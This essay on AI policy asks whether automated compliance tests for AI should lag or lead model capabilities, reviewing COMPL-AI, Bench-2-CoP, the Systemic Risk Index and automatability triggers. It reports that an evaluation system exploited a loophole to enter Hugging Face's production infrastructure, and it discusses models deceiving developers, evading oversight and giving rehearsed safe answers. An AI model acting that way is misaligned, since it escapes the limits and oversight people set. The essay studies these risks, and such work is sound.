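# Should Automated Compliance Tools for AI Lag or Lead the Capabilities They Check?

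## What automated compliance tools check, and what it means to lag or lead

An automated compliance tool for AI is software that checks, with little human work, whether a model or its developer meets a requirement. The requirement may come from a statute, a technical standard or a company's own safety policy. A common form is the test suite, a fixed set of tasks or questions, with scoring rules, that engineers run on a model. A suite for a requirement about cyberattacks might contain a few hundred hacking exercises and score the model by how many it solves.

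People have to write those exercises, and they can only write them about a risk that someone has already named. Meanwhile, models gain new abilities within months. Lawmakers, developers and the people who build tests therefore have to decide whether the tools should come after the capabilities they check, once people can see what a model does and measure it properly, or before them, based on a forecast.

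Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, calls the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can check "verification asymmetry", and argues that it is widening. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares AI testing to chip manufacturing. A factory can test a wafer at the end of the line and learn only that it failed, or measure at every step and learn which step went wrong in time to act. He thinks frontier models (the most capable of their day) are mostly tested at the end of the line, in a process that ships every six months. The gap varies by field. When an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, anyone could download its proofs and verify them in minutes, but Taylor sees verification in engineering, biotechnology and defence as well behind that. He argues for public testing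 tools but does not measure the gap.

### Two meanings of automated compliance

People use "automated compliance tools" both for test suites that score a model against a requirement and for AI systems that do the work of a compliance department. The two overlap, since an AI system can run a test suite, but they go out of date in different ways.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes a design with two programs. The Inspector uses information about an AI system to determine whether it complies with a given regulation. It might do this with test suites, hand-written rules or a language model. If it finds a breach, it passes the diagnosis to the Mechanic, which tries to fix the problem, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then checks the system again. This repeats until the Inspector finds no more breaches, so a flaw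 it can't detect can remain in the system.

Marino and Lane argue for automation partly because of cost and mainly because of speed. On cost, they cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the total expense of an AI system. On speed, they note that an AI system today may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and that its developers alter it constantly, so it has probably changed by the time human assessors finish their review. They therefore want the Inspector to work with low latency, meaning that each check should run quickly. How long people take to devise a check is a separate matter, and a suite that runs in ten minutes can still consist entirely of tasks that became too easy for models a year ago.

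Lawyers discussing automated compliance tend to think of the work a compliance department does. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, expect AI systems to run safety evaluations, compile information about a model's design and data, summarise what went into its training and fill in transparency reports. Monitoring a model after release is similar work. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who expects automation to push the cost of compliance close to zero. Software can also do some red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, but O'Keefe and Frazier note that human red-teaming is still a mainstay of safety practice and may be hard to automate. Any rule that makes a developer wait several months before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, will also be hard to automate.

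A test suite changes only when its authors revise it. An AI red-teamer can improve whenever someone swaps in a newer model, so it may stay closer to the capabilities of the models it attacks, though people still have to decide what counts as a failure.

### Three dates and the evaluation lag

For any single risk, three dates matter. The capability date is when a model first has the ability in question. The test date is when a workable test for that ability exists. The rule date is when a law, code or standard requires the test. The evaluation lag is the distance between the test and the capability:

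evaluation lag = test date − capability date

It is positive when models got there first and negative when the test did. The rule date does not enter into it.

A test can be ahead of the law but behind the capability it checks. Suppose that in March 2027 a model first becomes able to take over a water plant's control software without human help. Evaluators finish a workable test in September, and a regulator makes it compulsory in January 2028. The test's makers can truthfully advertise that it is four months ahead of the law, but it is also six months behind the capability. During those six months, anyone with access to the model could use an ability that nobody was measuring.

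In a different case, a law requires the test from January 2027, no workable test exists until June, and no model acquires the ability until December. The tool is five months behind the law, and until it arrives developers cannot comply, because nobody knows how to meet the requirement. But the tool arrives six months before the ability, so the evaluation lag is minus six months and no dangerous ability has gone unmeasured. Saying that a tool "lags" or "leads" therefore means little without saying what it lags or leads.

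The capability date is the hardest of the three to pin down. Without a test, nobody notices when a model gains an ability, and evaluators can often date it only in hindsight, by running a new test on old models or because something has gone wrong. The date they find also depends on how hard they try to draw the ability out. A model given careful instructions, suitable software and many attempts may complete a task that it fails when asked once and plainly.

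### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, such as finding a way into a company's servers. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given situation, such as going through an opening it has found when its task gives it no legitimate reason to. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, for example by having it try to break into realistic computer networks.

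An incident in the summer of 2026 involved all of these at once. In Taylor's account, a system using OpenAI's models was running a cyber-capability evaluation when it found a security loophole and used it to get inside the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The evaluation's score measured hacking skill, which is separate from how readily such a system strays outside its test. The break-in accidentally provided one data point on the latter.

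It is still practical to test capability first, because a model that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its tendencies. A low score on a good capability test therefore makes testing propensity much less urgent. Once the score is high, propensity must be tested too.

### What the laws now require

Four jurisdictions matter most here. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, its powers to enforce the duty, with fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, began a year later. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems have been delayed until December 2027,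 or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it requires certain developers of large models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, disclose more about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework. It takes effect for frontier developers on 1 January 2027 and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration for these large developers opened in November 2026, and lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as starting in 2027.

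European enforcement has so far consisted mostly of discussions and requests for information. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool, although it can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations.

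Neither the European article nor the New York statute contains a test. The EU AI Act calls for protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" and lets providers show compliance through a code of practice until a formal European standard appears. That code has its own list of capabilities to examine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves more to the company. A large developer must describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its assessments and keep to its own framework. So it seems a developer could comply by choosing a lax threshold, announcing it and keeping to it.

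This makes the rule date less clear. Although a general duty to test is already in force in Europe, which test satisfies it depends on what evaluators have built. A better suite can therefore come into use without new legislation, but the law cannot be more up to date than the available tools.

The New York text also requires large developers to assess risks from models they use only internally, which matters because a model's capability date falls before its public release. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident if the deception subverts the developer's controls, shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The last condition resembles the distinction between what a model can do (its capability), which testers can show by provoking the behaviour, and what it tends to do (its propensity), for which unprovoked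 behaviour is evidence.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty is older than AI. Technology tends to change faster than laws and regulators can, which writers on technology policy call the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) connects it with an argument in David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

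Collingridge's dilemma, as quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, is that people can control a technology early on but know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. By the time everyone could see the harm, decades later, the technology was very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that a mature technology is hard to change because many others have grown up around it and would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in the technology's survival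 form around it and obstruct control.

Both sides of the dispute over timing use Collingridge's dilemma, but they emphasise different halves of it. People who would wait point out that little is known early on, so a rule or test is likely to aim at the wrong thing, while people who would act early point out that change is harder later. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually find themselves on opposing sides of AI policy, describe the same disagreement without mentioning Collingridge. In their account, the side that favours regulation is tempted to act at the first chance because it fears being late more than being wrong, and the other side would rather keep its options open for now. Both halves of the dilemma can be true at once, so citing it does not settle the dispute.

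Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better prediction. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it, both at little expense. For AI testing, that would suggest test suites that evaluators can replace quickly and rules that don't lock in any one suite. Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of which mistakes are coming. If no one in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, no one could have budgeted for monitoring it, and the instruments did not exist either.

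The objection applies to AI almost unchanged, because evaluators cannot quickly replace a test they do not know they need. But Croy also thinks that Collingridge overstated how hard it is to foresee a technology's effects. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Where AI lies is a factual question that depends on how fast evaluators can replace tests that models have outgrown and how far ahead anyone can foresee a dangerous capability.

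People hold roughly four positions on this question. Some would wait until a capability has appeared and a reliable tool can test for it. O'Keefe and Frazier, for example, propose that a rule take effect only once software can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Others would build the tests in advance, so they are ready for the first capable model. A third, more restrictive group would hold back development until adequate tests exist. A fourth group doubts that any list of tests will ever be complete, and would give developers an open-ended duty to look for risks that no rule names.

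## How legal text becomes a test suite, and what the suite leaves out

Researchers have tried more than once to turn the EU AI Act, which is broadly worded, into tests. High-risk AI systems, for example, must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". To test a language model against that requirement, someone has to choose exact questions and a rule for scoring the answers, and each choice makes the test narrower than the legal duty.

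### From legal article to score

The first suite to cover the whole Act was COMPL-AI. INSAIT (2024), a research institute in Sofia, announced it in October 2024 with ETH Zurich and the company LatticeFlow AI. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) describe their method in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They collected every requirement in the Act that could apply to a language model, restated each as a property that AI researchers already study, such as robustness, and filed it under one of the six ethical principles in the Act's preamble. For each property, they picked benchmarks (published test suites that others can run). They then converted every result to a number between 0 and 1 and took averages.

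This produced 18 technical requirements and up to 23 benchmarks, which they ran on 12 models of the time, from the small Llama 2-7B to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

COMPL-AI's cyberattack resilience requirement shows how a legal requirement can narrow when it becomes a test. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. COMPL-AI places both under the principle of technical robustness and safety. Guldimann and colleagues were testing models without the servers and software around them, so they kept only the threats that reach a model through its input. These are jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker inserts into the text a model reads.

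They then took two existing collections of hand-written attacks. In TensorTrust, the attacker tries to hijack the model's task or make it reveal its secret instructions. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios in which the model must keep to a rule under pressure. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.77 on the two together and Mistral-7B scored 0.27. Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's 0.77 with its 0.90 for robustness gives 0.83 for the principle, and averaging the five principles that have scores gives 0.84 overall. (Averaging over the requirements directly gives 0.81.)

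The resulting score leaves out a lot. If a thief copied the model's weights from a badly guarded server, that would be a serious cybersecurity failure, but the score would stay at 0.77. The benchmarks also measure only whether people can attack the model, not whether the model can attack anyone else. Testing that requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, and COMPL-AI had none.

The averages can also be misread. Guldimann and colleagues weighted everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. But a company that breaches one article cannot make up for it by doing well on another, so 0.84 does not mean "84% compliant". The researchers acknowledge that without official standards they cannot determine from a score whether a model complies. They concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, but mainly because developers had published too little about their training data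 and methods, which anyone can check without a benchmark.

### Requirements that did not become tests

Only half of the 18 requirements ended in scores that differed between models.

| What happened | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks gave different scores to different models | Robustness, cyberattack resilience, copyright, general capabilities, interpretability, disclosure of AI presence, bias, fairness, toxicity |
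| A test existed, but all models scored the same or the researchers could not run it | Privacy, traceability, suitability of training data |
| The suite used a form or reused other results | General description, environmental impact, summary of risks, summary of evaluations |
| No test | Explainability, corrigibility |

Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for explainability. A model will explain its answer if someone asks, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Corrigibility had no agreed technical definition or benchmark. Guldimann and colleagues took the term from Article 7, which lists factors for deciding whether a type of system should count as high-risk, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. AI safety researchers usually use the term differently, to describe whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

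Guldimann and colleagues derived no technical requirement from the Act's first principle, human agency and oversight. They reasoned that it concerns how people deploy a system, and so places no demand on the underlying model. That seems hasty, because whether a model tries to get around its supervisors depends partly on the model, and evaluators can test for it.

Some of the tests that did run revealed little. Every model got a perfect score for privacy, and copyright scores were between 0.98 and 1.00. Without the training data, the researchers had to guess which books and whose personal details a model might have memorised, and they mostly found nothing. They acknowledge that this makes the two benchmarks largely ineffective. The zeros for traceability are more informative, because they show that no model came with a built-in watermark, although the Act requires providers to mark AI-generated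 text so that software can detect it.

The explainability requirement comes from Article 13, which covers high-risk systems. The EU has delayed its rules for those systems, so researchers have more time to find a test before the requirement applies.

### The suite since 2024

The developers kept using COMPL-AI to test newer models. LatticeFlow AI reported that DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs) did well on toxicity but fell short on cybersecurity and bias.

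As of March 2026, the project page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, described an update in progress. The suite now runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and includes harder tests of general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam. Several benchmarks now work differently, so old and new scores are not comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name.

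The page lists tests under nine headings. None covers privacy or copyright, and there is still no dangerous-capability evaluation. One goal of the update, about eight months after the EU's final code of practice appeared, was to support the code's safety chapter.

### What the Code of Practice lists

That chapter is much more specific than the Act about what to look for. It is part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake finished that July. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

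Developers who sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

They must also look for further risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must repeat the process for every major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model.

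A longer list covers 13 capabilities and nine propensities that can contribute to these four risks. The capabilities include offensive hacking, evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research. The propensities include hallucination (stating false things as fact) and colluding with other AI systems.

The Code also has rules on how to test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must draw out a model's abilities with state-of-the-art methods, which can include extra computing time, tools and further training. The effort must match what a capable wrongdoer could do. Asking a model a fixed list of questions once would fall well short of that.

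### Bench-2-CoP

In August 2025, a month after the final Code, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how much of this list the best-known benchmarks cover. They went through public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies report. From that list they chose five:

- MMLU, with 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects
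- BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias
- CommonsenseQA, with 10,962 questions that call for common sense
- Big Bench Hard, with 6,511 difficult questions on varied tasks
- TruthfulQA, with 790 questions that invite popular falsehoods

They added the 2,500 expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. This brought the total to 194,955 questions.

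The researchers had too many questions to sort by hand, so they used a language model as a judge to identify which of the Code's 22 capabilities and propensities each question tested. To check the judge, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark, and the researchers compared three models against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.

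The table gives the number of questions the judge assigned to each item on the Code's list.

| Capability | Questions | Propensity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing text, images, sound and other media | 9,502 | Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 | Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 |
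| Using tools and computers | 191 | Lawlessness | 1,353 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |
| Autonomy | 5 | | |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | | |
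| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | | |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 | | |

MMLU supplies more than half of the questions, so Prandi and colleagues also calculated each category's share within each of the six benchmarks and averaged the results. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's regulation-relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned reliability. The averages for all categories add up to about 136% because a question can count in more than one category.

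The hallucination figure is less impressive than it looks. Nearly 89,000 of those questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although a model can answer wrongly without making anything up. Prandi and colleagues point this out and regard TruthfulQA's few hundred questions as the better test.

The judge filed about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under harmful use of capabilities, and almost exactly as many under hallucination and under reliability. The exam is academic, and the matching counts suggest that the judge attached the same three labels to question after question. Prandi and colleagues seem too trusting when they take the harmful-use count to mean that the exam gives harmful use a high priority.

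Their totals for the Code's four main risks have a similar problem. They report that 88.2% of the corpus relates to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is so high because they counted hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and only 642 questions were about persuading or deceiving anyone.

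### What the zeros mean

The zeros are believable as a description of these six benchmarks, because nobody would expect an exam or a bias questionnaire to include a question on, say, self-replication. The check on the judge is weak evidence for the zeros, since its sample of 597 questions may have included none on such topics.

They partly reflect which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. The researchers left out coding benchmarks because they considered them largely unrelated to safety, although a model that automates AI research would spend much of its time writing code. SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using, was among the 23 benchmarks in their survey but not among the final six. That may be one reason they found only 17 questions on CBRN.

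Tests designed for dangerous capabilities did exist. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) calls cybersecurity testing quite mature and points to Meta's CyberSecEval. For loss of control, he cites the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. He also mentions a survey of 144 safety evaluations, some of them about power-seeking. But he describes testing for both manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. A time horizon also measures how long a task a model can complete alone, not whether it can hide what it is doing.

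Companies also commission tests that outsiders cannot inspect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro by external testers, whom Google did not name. The tests covered harm to society and risks from autonomous systems, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

Prandi and colleagues knew about such work. They reply that they were studying the evidence developers publish in a standard form, and that confidential tests do not help the public hold anyone to account. This is a fair defence of their narrower conclusion, that popular public benchmarks cannot by themselves show that a company meets the Code. It does not support their stronger claim that there are "no established methods or early warning systems" for self-replication and automated AI research, because they searched six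 general benchmarks and not the specialised tests.

The Code listed evasion of oversight, self-replication and automated AI research when the best-known general-purpose public benchmarks contained nothing on them. For autonomy, however, METR had already published a specialised measure, its time-horizon work, in March 2025, four months before the final Code. The evaluation lag cannot be calculated from these dates, because Bench-2-CoP does not establish when, or whether, any model acquired these capabilities.

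### The Systemic Risk Index

A newer project, the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, starts from the Code's four risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present the index, a public dashboard from September 2026, in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to run on 18 models. Scores go up to 100, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

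A model may have seen a public question during training and learned the safe answer. The researchers therefore give each model the original item but base the final score only on altered versions. One version rewords the request, and another switches it between formal and casual language. A third changes its form, for example to a request to list the steps. A fourth adds a follow-up message asking the model whether it is sure and telling it to reconsider.

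Each request also comes in an "agentic scenario", a fictional job that another model, Hermes 4 70B, writes for the model under test. The job includes documents, a conversation history and some pressure to get the task done. A bare request for propaganda might become an assignment at a consulting firm, with meeting notes. Two language models grade most of the answers, and they agree with human graders about as well as the humans agree with each other.

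Changing the wording had little effect on average, moving no model's score by more than 3.5 points. The scenarios had a larger effect. Eleven of the 18 models scored lower in them than on the original items, and seven scored higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91.

The dashboard can show an average over the altered versions or a worst case, which takes the lowest score on each item. Switching to the worst case lowered models' scores by 15 to 37 points. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because the lowest of several uneven scores is always below their average. The differences between models are more informative, because the average can hide them. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36.

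Many of the benchmarks in the index measure whether a model agrees to help with something harmful, and others record its stated views or its habits in conversation. Both kinds measure something closer to propensity than to capability. For cyber offence, for example, the index uses AgentHarm, which gives the model criminal jobs but no tools. A model scores badly if it accepts a job and well if it refuses, regardless of whether it could do the job. The index also includes WMDP, a quiz on knowledge relevant to weapons, but the researchers don't count it towards the grade. Correct answers lower the WMDP score. In the worst-case view, where a model only has to answer one version of a question correctly, every provider scored below 10 out of 100 because its models got nearly all the answers right.

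Coverage of the four risks is also very uneven. Manipulation has 11 benchmarks, though some are only loosely related to it, such as one with questions about political leaders' approval ratings. Loss of control has only one, a multiple-choice questionnaire on topics such as whether the model desires power or self-preservation and whether it would join other AIs against its human operators. Models have learned from a lot of human writing about how a safe AI should answer, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would evade oversight given the chance, and no evidence of whether they could.

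Emmerson and colleagues let users bring capability in through a slider. If s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general intelligence index and w is the weight the user gives to capability, then

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The score depends only on behaviour when w = 0 and only on capability when w = 1, where a more capable model scores lower. A model with s = 80 and c = 60 gets 80 at w = 0, about 57 at w = 0.5 and 40 at w = 1. This is a sensible way to reflect that a model willing to help with crimes is more worrying when it is more capable. But c measures general ability, so two models with the same c could differ greatly in how much they know about viruses.

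The researchers acknowledge these limits and say that the index does not certify any model as safe or compliant, but users may not understand this. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Whether computational compliance could catch a risk the law does not name

COMPL-AI and the Systemic Risk Index both produce scores that people must then act on. Marino and Lane want to automate that step too. They propose "computational compliance", in which algorithms would steer an AI system towards compliance throughout its life, as the system, its data and the law change. An algorithm called the Inspector would keep looking for breaches, and another called the Mechanic would repair them.

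A single score is useless for this because it doesn't identify what the Mechanic has to fix. They give COMPL-AI's score as an example. If a training dataset has too many errors, the Inspector should identify the dataset and the part of Article 10 that it breaches, so the Mechanic can correct the data. If a model leaks personal information, the Mechanic might retrain it with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, a supervising algorithm could pause the whole system.

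This is a proposal for research, and many of the repair tools do not exist yet. Marino and Lane suggest measuring progress with "snapshots", complete copies of AI systems at a given moment, some compliant with a regulation and some not. Human experts would label the breaches, and an Inspector would do well if its findings matched theirs.

Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability that no law, code or standard mentions. The Inspector has to match its findings to a legal provision, and none applies, so it reports that the system complies. That answer would be correct according to the experts' labels, and the Mechanic would never start. When the Mechanic does run, it could make things worse. One repair that Marino and Lane suggest for an inaccurate model is to acquire more data and retrain it. The retrained model might be more accurate but also more capable in ways that nobody is checking, and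 the Inspector would pass it.

Such a system might still help in two ways. First, the Act has rules about logs, anomalies and cyberattacks, so the Inspector would receive up-to-date records of them, and an unfamiliar danger could show up there first. Second, an Inspector that used a language model might detect that danger, but its designers would have to instruct it to report things that break no rule, and a person would have to read the reports.

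A test suite can also miss the law's open-ended parts. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks in general, and the Code tells them to look beyond its own list. An Inspector could easily check that a developer had searched for other risks and documented the search, but whether the search was good enough is a matter of judgement. Experts may disagree, and when they do, there is no agreed answer to measure the Inspector against. Marino and Lane concede that if compliance really has such grey areas, they threaten the value and viability of the whole approach.

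Once lawmakers have named a risk and evaluators have written a test for it, a system like this could run the test on every new version of a model, perhaps within hours. That would shorten the time between a rule and compliance with it, but not the evaluation lag.

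## The case for waiting until a capability and a reliable test for it exist

A test written before a capability exists relies on a guess about what the capability will look like. Evaluators have no model with the capability, so they cannot check whether the test would detect it. If they guess wrong and a law already requires the test, developers will spend money on a measurement of little use. People who favour waiting want to see what models can do first, and to require a test only after someone has shown that it works.

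Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, leans toward waiting. In the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), he says that "everyone agrees we want evidence-driven policy". His main fear is path dependence, in which a well-meant early law steers AI development in one direction when another might have been safer. He worries that laws become hard to change, much as Collingridge worried that technologies do.

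### What an early rule can get wrong

Laws that use computing power to decide which models to cover show how a measure can become outdated. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) explains that training computation predicted performance reasonably well. Using it as the measure also spared small companies, because 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023.

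Then developers began to build reasoning models, which can work longer on each answer, so a model trained with less computation can now match one trained with more if it is given more time. Computation is also getting cheaper. O'Keefe thinks a computation threshold may still be a reasonable proxy for risk, but he does not expect that to last. Frazier adds that a companion chatbot can push young users towards harmful behaviour without much computation.

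Although a threshold only decides who must comply, a test written into a statute could become outdated in the same way. Legislators can guard against this by letting someone revise the details. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a state agency to change the computation threshold starting in 2027.

Early rules can also burden small firms more than large ones. Large AI companies have compliance teams, while a start-up has to hire outside lawyers. Frazier estimates that just updating a privacy policy can cost a start-up $5,000, when its total spending averages about $55,000 a month. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found about a third of the apps on Google's app store left after the EU's data protection law took effect. This is a good argument against applying expensive tests to everyone, but a weaker one against the current rules for frontier models,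 which mostly fall on a handful of very large companies.

Finally, a bad test can reassure people who would otherwise keep looking for problems. When COMPL-AI gave every model a perfect score for privacy, its makers openly called the benchmark ineffective. A company that needed the score for a certificate would have had little reason to admit that. The harm depends on the legal effect of a pass. A poor test wastes money if a pass is one piece of evidence among several, but it can hide a danger if a pass ends the inquiry.

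O'Keefe, who worries more about acting too late, has a political objection to simply waiting. Legislatures mostly do nothing by default, so a promise to regulate once the evidence is in may never lead to a law, or may lead to one only after a catastrophe. His example is AI systems that could help someone engineer a new pathogen. COVID cost trillions of dollars, and he thinks society should be willing to spend a lot to prevent another pandemic.

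### How cheap compliance could become

O'Keefe and Frazier look for a compromise in the falling cost of compliance. As AI systems take over more compliance work, a given level of safety should cost less, so society could either save money or get more safety for the same spending.

Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, goes further. He expects the cost of compliance to fall so low that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". He argues that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work, and that AI already does some legal work well. After reviewing the EU AI Act, he concludes that AI can do at least part of the work for every compliance duty the Act imposes.

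Ohm also describes a German copyright case. EU law lets copyright owners forbid the collection of their work for data mining if they do so in a "machine readable" way. Some image owners had written the prohibition in ordinary English in their websites' terms of service. A Hamburg court accepted this as machine readable because language models can now read ordinary English. The legal duty to respect such notices therefore grew as the technology improved, without a new law or any official having to declare that the technology was ready.

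Ohm's near-zero figure covers only what he calls the "compliance burden", which is the work of understanding a rule, documenting compliance and coordinating people. It leaves out the cost of changing a product or giving up a profitable activity. If a developer has to withhold a model because it failed a test, Ohm would not count the lost revenue. He also accepts that running AI agents costs something, that software cannot replace a required review by a company's board, and that badly drafted rules are hard to automate.

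O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than Ohm does. They also raise what they call a sequencing problem. Automation lowers the cost of a rule only if the tools are available by the time the rule takes effect, so software that arrives in three years doesn't help a firm that has to comply next year.

O'Keefe and Frazier think it risky to impose expensive rules on AI today in the hope that compliance will become cheaper. Compliance costs do sometimes fall. Complying with the Clean Power Plan, an Obama-era rule on power plants, turned out to be much cheaper than originally estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

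### The automatability trigger

One proposal is to pass the law now with an automatability trigger, a clause that lets a rule take effect only once compliance with it can be automated reliably and cheaply. Frazier points out that "sunrise clauses" already make some laws wait for an event. For example, a privacy law may wait until the state has set up and staffed a privacy agency.

O'Keefe and Frazier present the trigger as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it for now commit to accepting it later. A fixed start date would also bind both sides, but AI progress is so uncertain that each side would fear the date was wrong.

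Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports a model's weights without authorisation, if the model was trained with more than $10 million worth of computation and gives real help to a person without advanced training in synthetic biology. To meet the second condition, the model must either raise that person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost, compared with having only the internet. Measuring this help currently takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company may not be able to afford.

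The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that

- can tell whether the bill covers a given model
- has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of at most 1% each
- is available to all affected firms on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation
- summarises its analysis so that a person can easily review it.

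All the numbers are placeholders, which legislators could change.

O'Keefe and Frazier would delay only the legal duty. They want people to build the tools sooner and suggest several ways to encourage this. Governments and philanthropists could pay for datasets and prototypes, subsidise computing power, or promise in advance to buy a tool that works. Developers could give toolmakers early access to restricted models. The trigger should also attract investment, because the first company to meet its conditions would have customers who are legally required to comply.

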